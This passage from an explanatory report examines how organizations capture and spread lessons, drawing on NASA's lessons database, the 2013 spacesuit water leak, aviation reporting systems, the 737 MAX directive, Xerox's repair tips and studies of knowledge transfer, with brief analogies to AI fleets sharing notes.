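Eight of the ten centres had not fully followed NASA's procedure for handling lessons, and four had no Lessons Learned Committee. The two that complied were the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which develops robotic spacecraft, and the Glenn Research Center in Ohio. Their contributions were very different. The table shows the Inspector General's figures for each centre's funding from headquarters and the lessons it contributed.

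| | Funding, 2006–07 | Lessons, 2006–07 | Funding, 2008–10 | Lessons, 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPL | $70,000 | 22 | $70,000 | 35 |
| Glenn | about $49,000 | 1 | about $470,000 | 5 |

From 2008 to 2010, headquarters spent $2,000 for every lesson from JPL and about $94,000 for every lesson from Glenn. These are not true costs per lesson. A NASA official told the auditors that Glenn's money also paid for knowledge-sharing activities across the agency. JPL added its own funds to the headquarters money.

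The figures for 2006 and 2007 still suggest that the gap was real. In those years Glenn received less funding than JPL, but JPL contributed 22 times as many lessons, so the gap predates the large increase in Glenn's budget.

The Inspector General found little correlation between funding and contributions but did not say what caused the gap. Both centres complied with the procedure, so compliance can't explain it. According to the audit, the JPL managers surveyed concentrated on JPL's own lessons process, which applies to every JPL project. This may help explain the gap, because a project that already has to record its lessons for JPL can pass them on to the NASA database with little extra work.

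JPL may also have had more to report. Eleven of the 28 managers in the survey worked there, so it ran a large share of NASA's recent missions. Both explanations are plausible, and the audit's figures can't distinguish between them. The figures also don't show whether JPL's 35 lessons helped other centres more than Glenn's five did.

Lesson counts can also be misleading. Contributions from all of NASA rose from 23 in 2009 to 94 in 2010, but 78 of the 94 were Space Shuttle lessons that the Kennedy Space Center submitted as the programme neared its end. Without those, the total would have fallen to 16, including ten from JPL.

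### Writing lessons into engineering standards

Six of the ten centres did not cross-reference their lessons to their engineering standards, which set out how engineers should design and test equipment. This may have mattered more than the low number of contributions, because engineers have to consult standards in their normal work.

The lesson from Mars Observer was only in a database, so someone had to think of searching for it. If NASA had instead written a standard requiring every lander to transmit data during its descent, the designers of the Mars Polar Lander would have come across the requirement while designing the radio system. Leaving out the equipment to save money or weight would have required an exception, which they would have had to defend at a review.

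A standard thus shows a lesson to the people who need it, much as the Naval Research Laboratory's planning software did, but it can also require them to act on it. A cross-reference is weaker than a requirement because it only links a lesson to the relevant part of the standard, but it still lets readers see what went wrong before and judge whether the reason for a rule still holds.

However, a wrong lesson in a standard does more damage than one in a database that few people read, because it affects every project that has to follow the standard. An organization that makes lessons compulsory therefore needs to validate them more carefully and review them from time to time. The audit did not measure whether the four centres that made the links (JPL, Glenn, Goddard and Johnson) repeated fewer mistakes than the other six.

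NASA now presents applying lessons as an essential step. *Lessons Learned*, a NASA web page still online in September 2026, divides the process into collecting, recording, disseminating and applying lessons. Applying them means changing processes, checklists, handbooks and formal policy. The page still describes the database as NASA's "principal mechanism" for collecting and sharing lessons. A public version is also available. Each entry describes the event behind the lesson and gives recommendations, according to NASA (2018), a federal data listing that the agency updated in April 2025.

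NASA kept the database after the audit, but it gives no usage figures on the page, so it is unclear whether managers use the database more than they did in 2012. NASA's four steps also leave out validation and any check that practice has changed.

### Water in an astronaut's helmet

On 9 July 2013, the crew of the International Space Station found between half a litre and a litre of water in astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet when he removed it after a spacewalk. The investigation board's report, NASA's *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013), explains how the crew concluded that his drink bag had leaked.

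The other astronaut, Christopher Cassidy, had seen no water when the two were face to face at the airlock, so the crew reasoned that the water must have entered Parmitano's helmet later, as the airlock filled with air. Parmitano had been leaning forward then, so his chest had probably pressed on the drink bag inside his suit, and his chin could have pinched its valve open.

This was a reasonable guess. The ground team accepted it without further investigation and told the crew to use a new drink bag on the next spacewalk, a week later. Neither briefing before that spacewalk covered the water.

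On 16 July, about 44 minutes into the second spacewalk, Parmitano felt water on the back of his head. At first he too guessed it came from his drink bag. About ten minutes after his first report, he said the leak was growing and was not from the bag, then drank what was left in it. The flight director still thought the bag was the likely source. The ground team called off the spacewalk roughly 23 minutes after Parmitano first mentioned water.

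By the time he got back to the airlock, water had covered his eyes, ears and nose. His radio kept cutting out, and he found his way by feeling along his safety tether. The board estimated that 1 to 1.5 litres had entered the helmet. CBS News' *NASA vows to correct problems that led to dangerous EVA leak* called the leak the most serious known incident during a NASA spacewalk.

The water came from the suit's life-support system, so changing the drink bag could not have fixed the leak. Debris had blocked small holes in a device that removes water from the oxygen circulating through the suit, and the water spilled into the ventilation loop and flowed to the helmet.

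The NASA board asked why so many experienced people had accepted the wrong explanation. It found that spacewalk specialists generally believed drink bags leak, but it could not find a clear reason why. Small amounts of water in helmets had also come to seem normal because they had never caused serious harm, which resembles superstitious learning. Staff also expected a formal anomaly investigation to take a lot of work, just when they were preparing for the next spacewalk. More than one later wished they had called a "time-out".

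The board concluded that a thorough investigation after the first spacewalk would most likely have found the fault. It could have included tests like those the crew ran the day after the second spacewalk. The crew filled the drink bag and pressed on it, and it did not leak. They refilled the suit's water tanks, which took 1.75 litres, consistent with the amount in the helmet plus what the suit would normally have used. Then they ran the suit's fan, which worked normally for about 14 minutes, but when they removed a test fitting, they heard a sucking sound and the fan stopped. They found water in the ventilation openings.

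The bag test was the weakest of these, because even a sound bag might have leaked if Parmitano's chin had held the valve open. The fan test was much more informative, because it pointed to the ventilation loop. But a quick version after the first spacewalk might have missed the fault, given how long the fan ran normally.

The crew could also have checked whether the drink bag, which holds about a litre, could account for all the water. If the water in the helmet, the water Parmitano had drunk and the water left in the bag added up to well over a litre, the bag could not have been the only source. A lower total would not have proved that the bag had leaked, but the check would have taken only a few minutes.

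Nobody in operations, engineering, safety or the astronaut corps challenged the explanation. These were the people NASA would have asked, so another expert opinion would probably not have helped, and someone had to test the equipment instead. The explanation spread in conversation rather than through the lessons database. Even if it had been submitted, a committee that consulted an expert might well have approved it, since it was significant, offered a specific remedy and seemed valid to the specialists. An AI developer would face a similar difficulty if it relied on one instance to validate a lesson from another instance of the same model.

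NASA soon sent the crew another procedure without testing it properly. The ground team told the crew to dry out the suit with a wet/dry vacuum cleaner. Engineers had checked only that the vacuum cleaner fitted a non-working suit. In orbit, the suction opened a valve on the suit's backup oxygen supply, which exposed the electric vacuum cleaner to pure oxygen and created a fire risk, though nothing caught fire. Staff told the board that they had felt pressure to do the job at the crew's next available opportunity.

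The board made 49 recommendations, including that NASA test procedures on flight hardware if they depend on a working system, and that it document and investigate every case of loose water in a spacesuit, even the small amounts that staff had come to accept. The board's chairman, Hansen, was still teaching the case years later. *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned* (Hansen, 2019) includes a part titled "EVA 22, what did we miss?" about the first spacewalk.

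Such investigations take astronauts' time, and the board found that staff often did not request that time because they expected managers to refuse. They were therefore deciding which risks the programme would take without knowing what else its managers had to weigh. The board recommended that anyone who needs crew time to support a system ask the programme's managers and let them decide.

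## Aviation: confidential reports and compulsory fixes

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Dulles airport near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the airlines had no system for sharing such warnings.

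The mistake arose because pilots and controllers understood the phrase "cleared for the approach" differently. A crew could take it as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, but that altitude was safe only after a point called Round Hill. West of Round Hill, where the mountain stands, the minimum altitudes ranged from 3,000 to 3,700 feet, according to Code7700's *Case Study TWA 514*. NASA reports that investigators also faulted the approach chart for not showing the altitude limits clearly enough.

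The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that various organizations had seen a problem with the phrase for several years. According to the Board's report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, United learned of its crew's escape through an anonymous reporting programme and then sent its crews a notice. United's own lessons system had therefore worked well, but the danger lay in the approach to Dulles, which pilots from every airline flew.

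The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, responded by funding a reporting system for the whole industry. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) started on 15 April 1976, according to NASA, which operates it. Nobody has to send a report to ASRS or act on one. When a type of aircraft has a dangerous fault, the FAA can issue a compulsory order called an airworthiness directive.

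### What happens to a pilot's report

The FAA was a poor choice to run the system because a pilot who admitted to flying at the wrong altitude would be confessing to the agency that can suspend her licence. The FAA recognized that this would discourage people from trusting the system, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA researchers designed the system to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter.

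Suppose a pilot turns onto the wrong taxiway at night because the arrow on a sign points between two taxiways. She sends NASA a report with her name and telephone number. Specialists check it for hazards and alert whoever can deal with any that are urgent. Past alerts have covered ambiguous taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana and a failed gyroscope in a Boeing 747's autopilot.

If her account is unclear, an analyst can call her back and ask what the sign looked like, which would be impossible if the report were anonymous. The analysts then combine her report with any others about the same event and remove the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify her. They code the report by subject and can add it to a public database with records back to 1988. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes this process and lists what NASA produces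 from the reports: bulletins to the authorities, newsletters that airlines use in training, monthly safety teleconferences and special studies.

Federal rules bar the FAA from using an ASRS report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA can still prove a violation from other evidence, such as radar records, but it normally waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and she has had no recent violations. So a pilot, unlike NASA's project managers, has a selfish reason to report her own mistake.

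The offer seems to attract reports. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, ASRS received about 400 reports a month when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023, and its total has passed two million. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter operators, put the average for early 2025 at about 11,000 a month.

Protection is probably only part of the explanation. A pilot who writes to ASRS has to describe what happened, but she doesn't have to work out the lesson, as NASA's managers did, or show that it would help anyone else. ASRS makes reporting easy by leaving the checking to others. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify or validate the reports, and that its job is to get them to authorities who can investigate. The database is therefore a very large collection of observations that someone else has to turn into lessons.

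### Why the reports can't give an accident rate

With two million reports, it is tempting to count those about, say, wrong turns on taxiways and conclude that the problem is getting better or worse. But the number of reports depends on two things:

reports = events × share of events that someone reports

NASA would get 20 reports if pilots made 100 wrong turns and reported 20% of them, or if they made 50 and reported 40%. Nobody knows what share pilots report, and it can change for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an airline's campaign to encourage reporting.

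ACSF had this problem with a separate voluntary programme for its members. Reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation thought that better weather, lighter traffic and safer flying might explain the fall, but acknowledged that members might have been reporting less.

The share of events that pilots report also differs by type. The waiver gives pilots the strongest reason to report when they think the FAA may already have noticed a violation, so the database probably overrepresents those violations relative to mistakes that nobody else could have seen. Pilots also can't report events they never notice, such as another aircraft passing close by.

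A report is still useful evidence that something can happen, so one credible account of a confusing sign is enough reason to inspect it.

### Close calls before the Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the Potomac River.

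Helicopters on the route had to stay at or below 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the river's east bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33. The gap shrank if the helicopter flew further out over the water, and the charts set no limit on how far out it could fly. The NTSB also found that the Black Hawk's crew probably saw an altimeter reading about 100 feet below their true altitude, because of errors that the design allowed.

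Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport for decades. Besides ASRS, airline pilots and controllers each have a voluntary reporting programme, in which a committee from management, the union and the regulator reviews reports. Controllers must also report certain events, and radar and flight recorders capture some encounters that nobody reports. The table gives the NTSB's figures for encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. Investigators compiled most of these figures only after the collision.

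| Record | Period | Encounters | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ASRS database | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 | 0 |
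| Commands from airliners' collision-avoidance equipment | 2021–2024 | 78 | about 20 |
| Radar, less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 | about 26 |
| Radar, less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 | about 4,700 |

The voluntary reports alone range from about one a year to 18, so they are a poor guide to the true number. The figure of 15,214 also needs care, because a nautical mile is about 1.85 kilometres and many of these encounters were legal. They may also have been safe, with the helicopter pilot having the airliner in sight and having agreed to stay clear of it, but radar doesn't show whether that was so. The 85 closest encounters, all involving arriving airliners, are more worrying.

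The reports also described the hazard well. One pilot had swerved about 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter while landing on runway 33. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, another pilot told ASRS that his jet had passed about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers hadn't mentioned, and he asked for better separation between planes and helicopters.

### Why the warnings changed so little

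The pattern is easier to see now than it was in 2024. The 85 reports from airline pilots were among 16,116 about the same airport, or about one in 190. The controllers' 90 compulsory reports were among more than 172,000. Someone would have had to suspect a problem with helicopters to search for it.

One statistic made Reagan National look safer than most airports. Airliners carry equipment that warns of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, commands the pilots to climb or descend. Between February 2020 and February 2025, airliners near Reagan National received 13.9 such commands per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the equipment gives no commands below 900 feet during a descent, because too many would be false alarms. Jets crossing Route 4 on their way to runway 33 were well below that height, so their pilots received no commands where the aircraft came closest.

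The FAA also had software that searched radar data for risky encounters. It flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the staff who reviewed them classed none as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers relied on subjective judgment and looked mostly at whether anyone had broken a rule. Helicopters could legally fly close to jets under visual separation, so reviewers looking for violations could clear such an encounter without considering whether the rule itself was safe.

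Some of the airport's controllers already knew about the danger, so a better search would not have been enough. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group with helicopter operators. The group proposed moving or removing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior FAA managers did not explain why it was not adopted. The group also asked for warnings on the helicopter chart where conflicts were most likely. The FAA refused because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement" and did not belong on that kind of chart.

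People at the tower had drawn a specific remedy from the reports but had no power to carry it out. The FAA had that power and was supposed to review the helicopter routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it did. NASA's independence had made it easier to report problems to someone outside the FAA, but it gave neither NASA nor the controllers any way to make the FAA change its own route.

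Some people at the tower also doubted they could speak up safely. A former quality specialist told investigators that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising problems. Other controllers said they felt comfortable reporting, and they had filed 520 voluntary reports over about 12 years. Formal protection for people who file reports doesn't prevent a manager from making their work unpleasant.

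In the meantime, controllers and pilots adapted to the crowded airspace. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress that controllers had a "make it work" habit. They relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid the jets, because that kept traffic moving. An Army instructor pilot admitted that he sometimes reported an aircraft in sight before he had found it, if he knew it was far away. The NTSB thought the instructor on the Black Hawk had probably picked up the same habit. He reported the jet in sight, but was probably looking at the lights of a different airplane.

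This was close to the superstitious learning that Levitt and March described. Every evening without an accident seemed to confirm that the practice was safe. Yet if every encounter had the same independent risk, even 15,214 encounters without a collision would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk greater than about 1 in 5,000. At 4,700 encounters a year, a risk of 1 in 5,000 would cause nearly one collision a year. Earlier years without a collision make so high a risk unlikely, but they also gave people more reason to trust the practice.

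The Army knew even less about the problem than the FAA. The battalion that flew in Washington had filed no hazard reports about the helicopter routes, and the Army did not analyse flight data from its Black Hawks for safety. In radar data that the FAA already had, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights through the northern part of Route 4 between January 2024 and January 2025 exceeded the height limit at least once. The Army took no part in the main programmes through which airlines and the FAA pool safety data, so half a century after TWA 514, a warning could still fail to spread beyond the organizations that had it.

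Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit. When investigators told one operator, it changed its procedures. This is a single case, but it suggests that some of the failure would have been easy to fix. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such an event, agree on an objective definition of a close encounter, and publish a database of these encounters.

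The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on data and recommendations first among the probable causes. It also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. An organization that had acted on every warning might still have had an accident that night. But as with the Army's plan to prevent friendly fire, an available remedy became urgent only after a disaster. Controllers had been suggesting something like it for years, and the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision.

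### How an airworthiness directive works

When the fault is in an aircraft, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to inspect, repair, change or stop using a product such as an aircraft or engine. The FAA does this when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. It normally publishes a proposal and invites comments first, but in an emergency it can make the order take effect at once.

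The evidence comes from accidents and from reports of faults in service. FAA engineers assess it through a process called Monitor Safety/Analyze Data, which covers everything from gliders to airliners, as the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains. For airliners and business jets they estimate how many accidents the fault would cause if nobody fixed it. In simplified form, the calculation is:

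expected crashes = flights left in the fleet's life × chance of the fault per flight × chance that the fault causes a crash

If the risk for the fleet is above 0.02, the FAA must at least issue a directive, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. This low threshold means the FAA doesn't have to wait for a second accident. It also makes the result sensitive to the last factor, which can depend on how well pilots cope with the fault.

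Each directive sets out what operators must do and by when. Operators must record in the aircraft's maintenance records how and when they complied, and FAA inspectors can check the records and the aircraft. Flying an aircraft that doesn't comply is illegal. None of the lessons systems at NASA or in the Army had such a strict check. An inspector can confirm that an airline has replaced a cracked bracket. When a directive requires pilots to respond differently to an emergency, the inspector can confirm that the new page is in the manual, but can't tell from the page how a crew will respond.

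### The 737 MAX directive

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. Flight-control software called MCAS relied on that one sensor and kept pushing the nose down.

The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days later. It covered both versions of the 737 MAX then in service and warned of what could happen if the flight controls received a false high reading from a single sensor (Creedy, 2018, *US regulator issues emergency directive on new Boeing 737s*). Airlines had to revise the flight manual to tell crews to use the runaway stabilizer procedure, according to a library summary of the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). The stabilizer is the tail surface that helps hold the nose up or down, and an electric motor moves it. If it moves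 when it shouldn't, pilots switch off the motor and turn a cockpit wheel by hand. Boeing began work on a software change, but airlines kept flying with the old version in the meantime.

For this to work, a crew had to recognize the fault as a runaway stabilizer, which was hard because the same bad sensor set off several other warnings and MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts instead of continuously. The crew also had to act before the aircraft picked up too much speed, and be strong enough to turn the wheel against the force of the air. The directive's instructions were right, but they worked only if crews could carry them out in a few frightening minutes near the ground.

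On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its pilots knew to switch off the stabilizer motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand. They apparently switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. They had left the engines near take-off power, and might have succeeded if they had slowed down earlier. That is a fair criticism of the crew, but it also shows how much the FAA was asking of any crew facing this fault.

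After issuing the directive but months before the second crash, the FAA completed an analysis of what would happen if nobody changed the flight control system. The House transport committee published the analysis in December 2019. FlightGlobal reported the estimate as 15 fatal accidents over the fleet's life. The Columbian gives the unrounded figures of 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over 30 to 40 years, or about one crash every two to three years.

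According to The Hill's *FAA review cited high risk of Boeing 737 Max crashes*, an FAA spokesperson defended the agency's decision by saying that it had issued the directive because it knew from the beginning that the aircraft was unsafe, and that such analyses tend to overstate risk. The estimate of 15.4 also assumed that the fleet would not be fixed, so the FAA could argue that it had never accepted that level of risk.

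But the outcome then depended on how much the directive reduced the risk. If nine in ten of the better-informed crews had handled the emergency correctly, 1.5 crashes would have remained over the life of the fleet. If 99 in 100 had done so, about 0.15 would have remained. The FAA could not learn which rate was right by checking that airlines had updated their manuals. It would have learned more from a simulator trial with ordinary airline pilots who didn't know which fault was coming.

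The second crash came 123 days after the directive. The FAA had estimated how often crashes would occur if the aircraft was not fixed. Even at the average rate in that estimate, the chance of a crash that soon was only about 14%, and it should have been lower still because the fleet was small at the time. One crash can't settle whether the estimate was wrong or the FAA was unlucky, but it makes an overestimate less plausible.

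The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with how it normally assesses risk, although there were areas to improve, according to HSToday. The National Academies reviewed the method itself, and The Columbian's report on that review describes FAA engineers using subjective judgments where they lacked data. The resulting number was very precise but rested partly on guesses about how people would behave.

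The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 after investigators found similarities between the two accidents (FAA, *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community*, 2019). In August 2020 it proposed another directive, this one that would require design changes before the aircraft could carry passengers again (FAA, 2020). Among other things, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. An airline can install such a change on every aircraft and an inspector can confirm that it is there, as with a robotaxi software recall. Pilots still had to train for the fault, but the FAA no longer relied on them as the main protection against it.

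## Firms: Xerox's repair tips and a consultancy's document library

In the 1990s, Xerox built a system called Eureka so that its photocopier and printer technicians could share repairs they had worked out. Respected colleagues tested each repair before other technicians received it. In the same decade, a large consulting firm gave its sales teams a library of documents from earlier work, and the teams that used it most were more likely to lose contested bids. Part of the difference is that the repairs were easier to check than the documents.

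### Tips for problems outside the manual

Eureka began as an AI project. In *Communal knowledge sharing*, Whalen and Bobrow (2011) describe building an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to diagnose faults, for technicians to run on their laptops. They then watched technicians at work and found that the program covered known faults, which were already in the manual. Technicians instead needed help when no standard solution seemed to apply, and in those cases they often invented one.

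Xerox turned to the fixes its technicians had worked out themselves. Suppose a copier reports a toner fault every morning. A technician follows the manual and replaces the sensor, but the fault persists, and she eventually finds a loose wire behind the sensor. She writes a tip that gives the symptom, the cause and the repair. A colleague whom other technicians respect for his knowledge of that model tests the tip and decides whether to approve it. If he does, a technician in another city who meets the same fault can find the tip on a laptop while at the machine.

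Xerox's reviewers had an advantage over NASA's review committees because they repaired the same machines as the people who wrote the tips, so they could try a tip instead of judging whether it sounded right.

Each tip carried its author's name, so colleagues would know who had solved a difficult problem and who had given bad advice. This gave technicians a reason to write tips and to be careful with them. Unlike a pilot's report of her own mistake, a repair tip is something to be proud of. An AI instance has no reputation among colleagues, so naming it on a note would help people trace the note but would do little to improve its quality.

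Xerox tried Eureka with its technicians in France before extending it to other countries, and estimated that it saved repair time and parts. Xerox was assessing its own system, so these estimates are not an independent evaluation. They still reflect changed behaviour more closely than NASA's monthly usage figures did, because a tip saves parts only if a technician acts on it.

Average savings can hide bad tips, so a fair measure has to include repeat calls. It also has to compare technicians with similar machines and experience, because the keenest technicians may be the first to take up a new tool and may have been faster before they had it.

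### When stored documents went with lost bids

The consulting firm had a better-stocked library than Xerox but got a worse result. In *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance*, Haas and Hansen (2005) studied a company they call Centra Consulting, which had more than 10,000 consultants in over 100 US offices. Centra had spent heavily on a searchable database of industry analyses, slides from earlier projects, standard prices and descriptions of its best practices. It also encouraged consultants to call colleagues for advice.

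Haas and Hansen sent a questionnaire to the team leaders for a random sample of recent sales bids. They ended up with 182 bids, of which Centra had won 112. Centra was the only bidder in 80 cases and won 84% of them. It won 44% of the other 102, where it had rivals. The estimates of harm come from 96 of these competitive bids, because six lacked some data.

The questionnaire measured four things that matter here:

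- **Documents:** how much the team had consulted the database for different parts of the proposal, on a seven-point scale
- **Advice:** how many hours of help the team had received from colleagues outside it
- **Experience:** how much the team already knew about the kind of work it was proposing, also on a seven-point scale
- **Competition:** how many other firms were bidding.

Haas and Hansen had expected both documents and advice to help. In their simplest model, advice made no clear difference, and teams that used more documents were less likely to win. An increase in document use of one standard deviation, or about 1.35 points on the scale, cut the estimated odds of winning by about three-quarters. That would lower a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 20%.

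The results depended on the team's experience and the number of rivals. Haas and Hansen plotted them for four kinds of bid, but their value for "few competitors" works out at slightly below zero rivals, and every competitive bid had at least one. The table therefore applies their full model to one rival and to six, which doesn't change the direction of any result.

| Team and situation | More documents | More advice |
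|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, one rival | Better odds | Better odds |
| Inexperienced, six rivals | Worse odds | Better odds |
| Experienced, one rival | Worse odds | Worse odds |
| Experienced, six rivals | Worse odds | Slightly better odds |

Documents helped only teams that were new to the work and faced little competition. This makes sense because a beginner can learn the basics of an industry from an old slide deck. An experienced team already knows the basics, so searching for, reading and rewriting documents takes hours away from the client's problem.

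The number of rivals matters because consulting firms tend to write similar documents. If six firms all start from a standard analysis of the car industry, the client receives several proposals that look alike. A consultant who asks a colleague instead can get advice that fits the client, because the colleague can hear about the case first and explain when her advice applies.

But a colleague could also attend the team's bid presentation. Haas and Hansen suggest that an expert's presence may reassure a client who can't easily judge the proposal. Some of the benefit of "advice" may therefore have come from having an expert at the meeting.

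Haas and Hansen (2007) returned to the question by studying 182 sales teams and looking separately at three aspects of their work, including whether the teams appeared competent. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Knowledge Sharing Deliver on Its Promises* reports that they found personal advice from experienced colleagues can improve the quality of the work. Whether a team wins a bid is too crude a measure to show that improvement.

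### Did the documents cause the losses?

Nobody at Centra assigned teams at random to use more or fewer documents, so the documents may not have caused the losses. A team that has no good idea for a client, or senses that the client prefers a rival, may search the database more because it is already losing.

To address this worry, Haas and Hansen controlled for the leader's sales experience, the size of the team, the length of the bid, how hard the solution was to put into words, whether Centra or a competitor was already working for the client, and Centra's overall experience in the field. These controls rule out several rival explanations, but none directly measures whether a team was short of ideas.

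Hindsight may also have biased the answers, because most leaders already knew the result. Those who had lost might have blamed the firm's documents and exaggerated how much their teams used them. But eighteen leaders answered while their bids were still open and then lost. Their average score for document use was 4.08, compared with 4.17 for leaders who already knew they had lost. Eighteen bids is a small sample, but if leaders had exaggerated a lot after losing, the gap should have been wider.

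The sizes of the effects are less reliable than their directions. The full model has 18 listed variables but only 96 bids, fewer than 50 of them wins. Statisticians usually want about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each variable. As Haas and Hansen added terms, the estimated harm from documents grew from −1.40 to −3.71 on the model's scale. The larger figure implies that an extra 1.35 points of document use would cut an average team's chance of winning from 50% to about 2%, which is hard to believe. The finding that documents do more harm to experienced teams is also statistically weak, significant only at the 10% level.

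The safest conclusion is that heavy document use was associated with lost bids at one firm during the boom of the late 1990s, plausibly because it wasted time and led to unoriginal proposals. Centra could have tested this by giving randomly chosen teams a short briefing instead of access to the whole library and comparing how many contracts each group won.

Even the cautious reading creates a problem for lessons-learned systems, because the documents may all have been accurate, though the study did not measure this. A correct industry analysis can still waste an expert's time or make a proposal look like everyone else's, and a reviewer who checked only for accuracy would approve it. AI instances can read much faster than consultants, so they would lose less time, but thousands of instances drawing on one store of notes could easily produce the same proposal for competing clients.

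Centra's managers made the problem worse by rewarding consultants for using the firm's knowledge. Performance reviews covered how much each consultant used it, and team leaders routinely asked whether people had checked the database. Haas and Hansen think this may explain why experts kept consulting documents they didn't need.

### Pizza stores that forgot

Organizations can also lose lessons they learned themselves. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) studied 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, all franchises of the same corporation but owned by ten franchisees. They used weekly data covering a year and a half, and found that the cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but that stores quite quickly lost much of what they had learned.

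Researchers usually model this kind of forgetting by discounting old experience:

experience this week = *λ* × experience last week + pizzas made last week

The number *λ* lies between 0 and 1. If it is 1, the store forgets nothing, and every pizza it ever made still helps. If *λ* were 0.9, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 35% of what the staff learned in a given week would remain after ten weeks, and less than 1% after a year. A store with steady sales would reach 94% of its maximum experience within six months, so a store open for five years would have almost no advantage over one open for six months.

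A firm can lose knowledge because trained staff leave or because those who stay get out of practice. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, developed a way to separate these causes and applied it to ambulance companies. They found that a sizeable loss of individual skill contributed to the forgetting, so a company that kept all its paramedics would still need to give them practice.

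Copying a model's weights protects an AI fleet from both causes, since the copies don't leave or lose skills through lack of practice. But while human forgetting removes some bad lessons along with the good ones, a fleet can perfectly preserve a lesson that is no longer true. Some developers let AI memories expire for this reason.

The pizza stores learned from each other only if the same franchisee owned them, even though they all sold the same corporation's pizza. A franchisee has good reason to spread a useful trick among her own stores, but little reason to share it with another franchisee. She also visits her stores and talks to their managers, which makes it easier to pass improvements on.

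Shared ownership isn't always enough for lessons to spread, however. *Franchising, Ownership, and Experience*, a study of failures among pizza restaurants in Texas, found that restaurants benefited from experience their owner had gained locally, but not from experience gained far away. A lack of motive can't easily explain this, because owners want their distant restaurants to survive too. Some knowledge may be hard to pass on without frequent visits, and some may apply only to one town, such as how many drivers to schedule on the night of a local football game.

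Both studies infer knowledge transfer from costs or survival, without observing anyone pass on a lesson. A capable owner might improve all her stores at the same time, which would look much like stores learning from each other. The contrast between local and distant experience is harder to explain that way, unless owners manage nearby restaurants better.

### Copying a practice without knowing why it works

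Large companies have trouble moving good practices even when their managers try hard. Szulanski (1996) studied 122 attempts in eight companies, using 271 observations. He called a practice "sticky" if it was difficult to move. He then used a statistical method to look for the combination of possible barriers most closely related to the difficulties.

Many managers blamed motivation, believing that one unit hoarded its knowledge or that another refused to use anything it had not invented. Szulanski found that problems with the knowledge itself and with people's ability to pass it on mattered more. His abstract names three main barriers:

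- **Lack of absorptive capacity:** the receiving unit doesn't know enough to understand and use the practice.
- **Causal ambiguity:** people don't know exactly why the practice works.
- **An arduous relationship:** the two units find it hard to work together.

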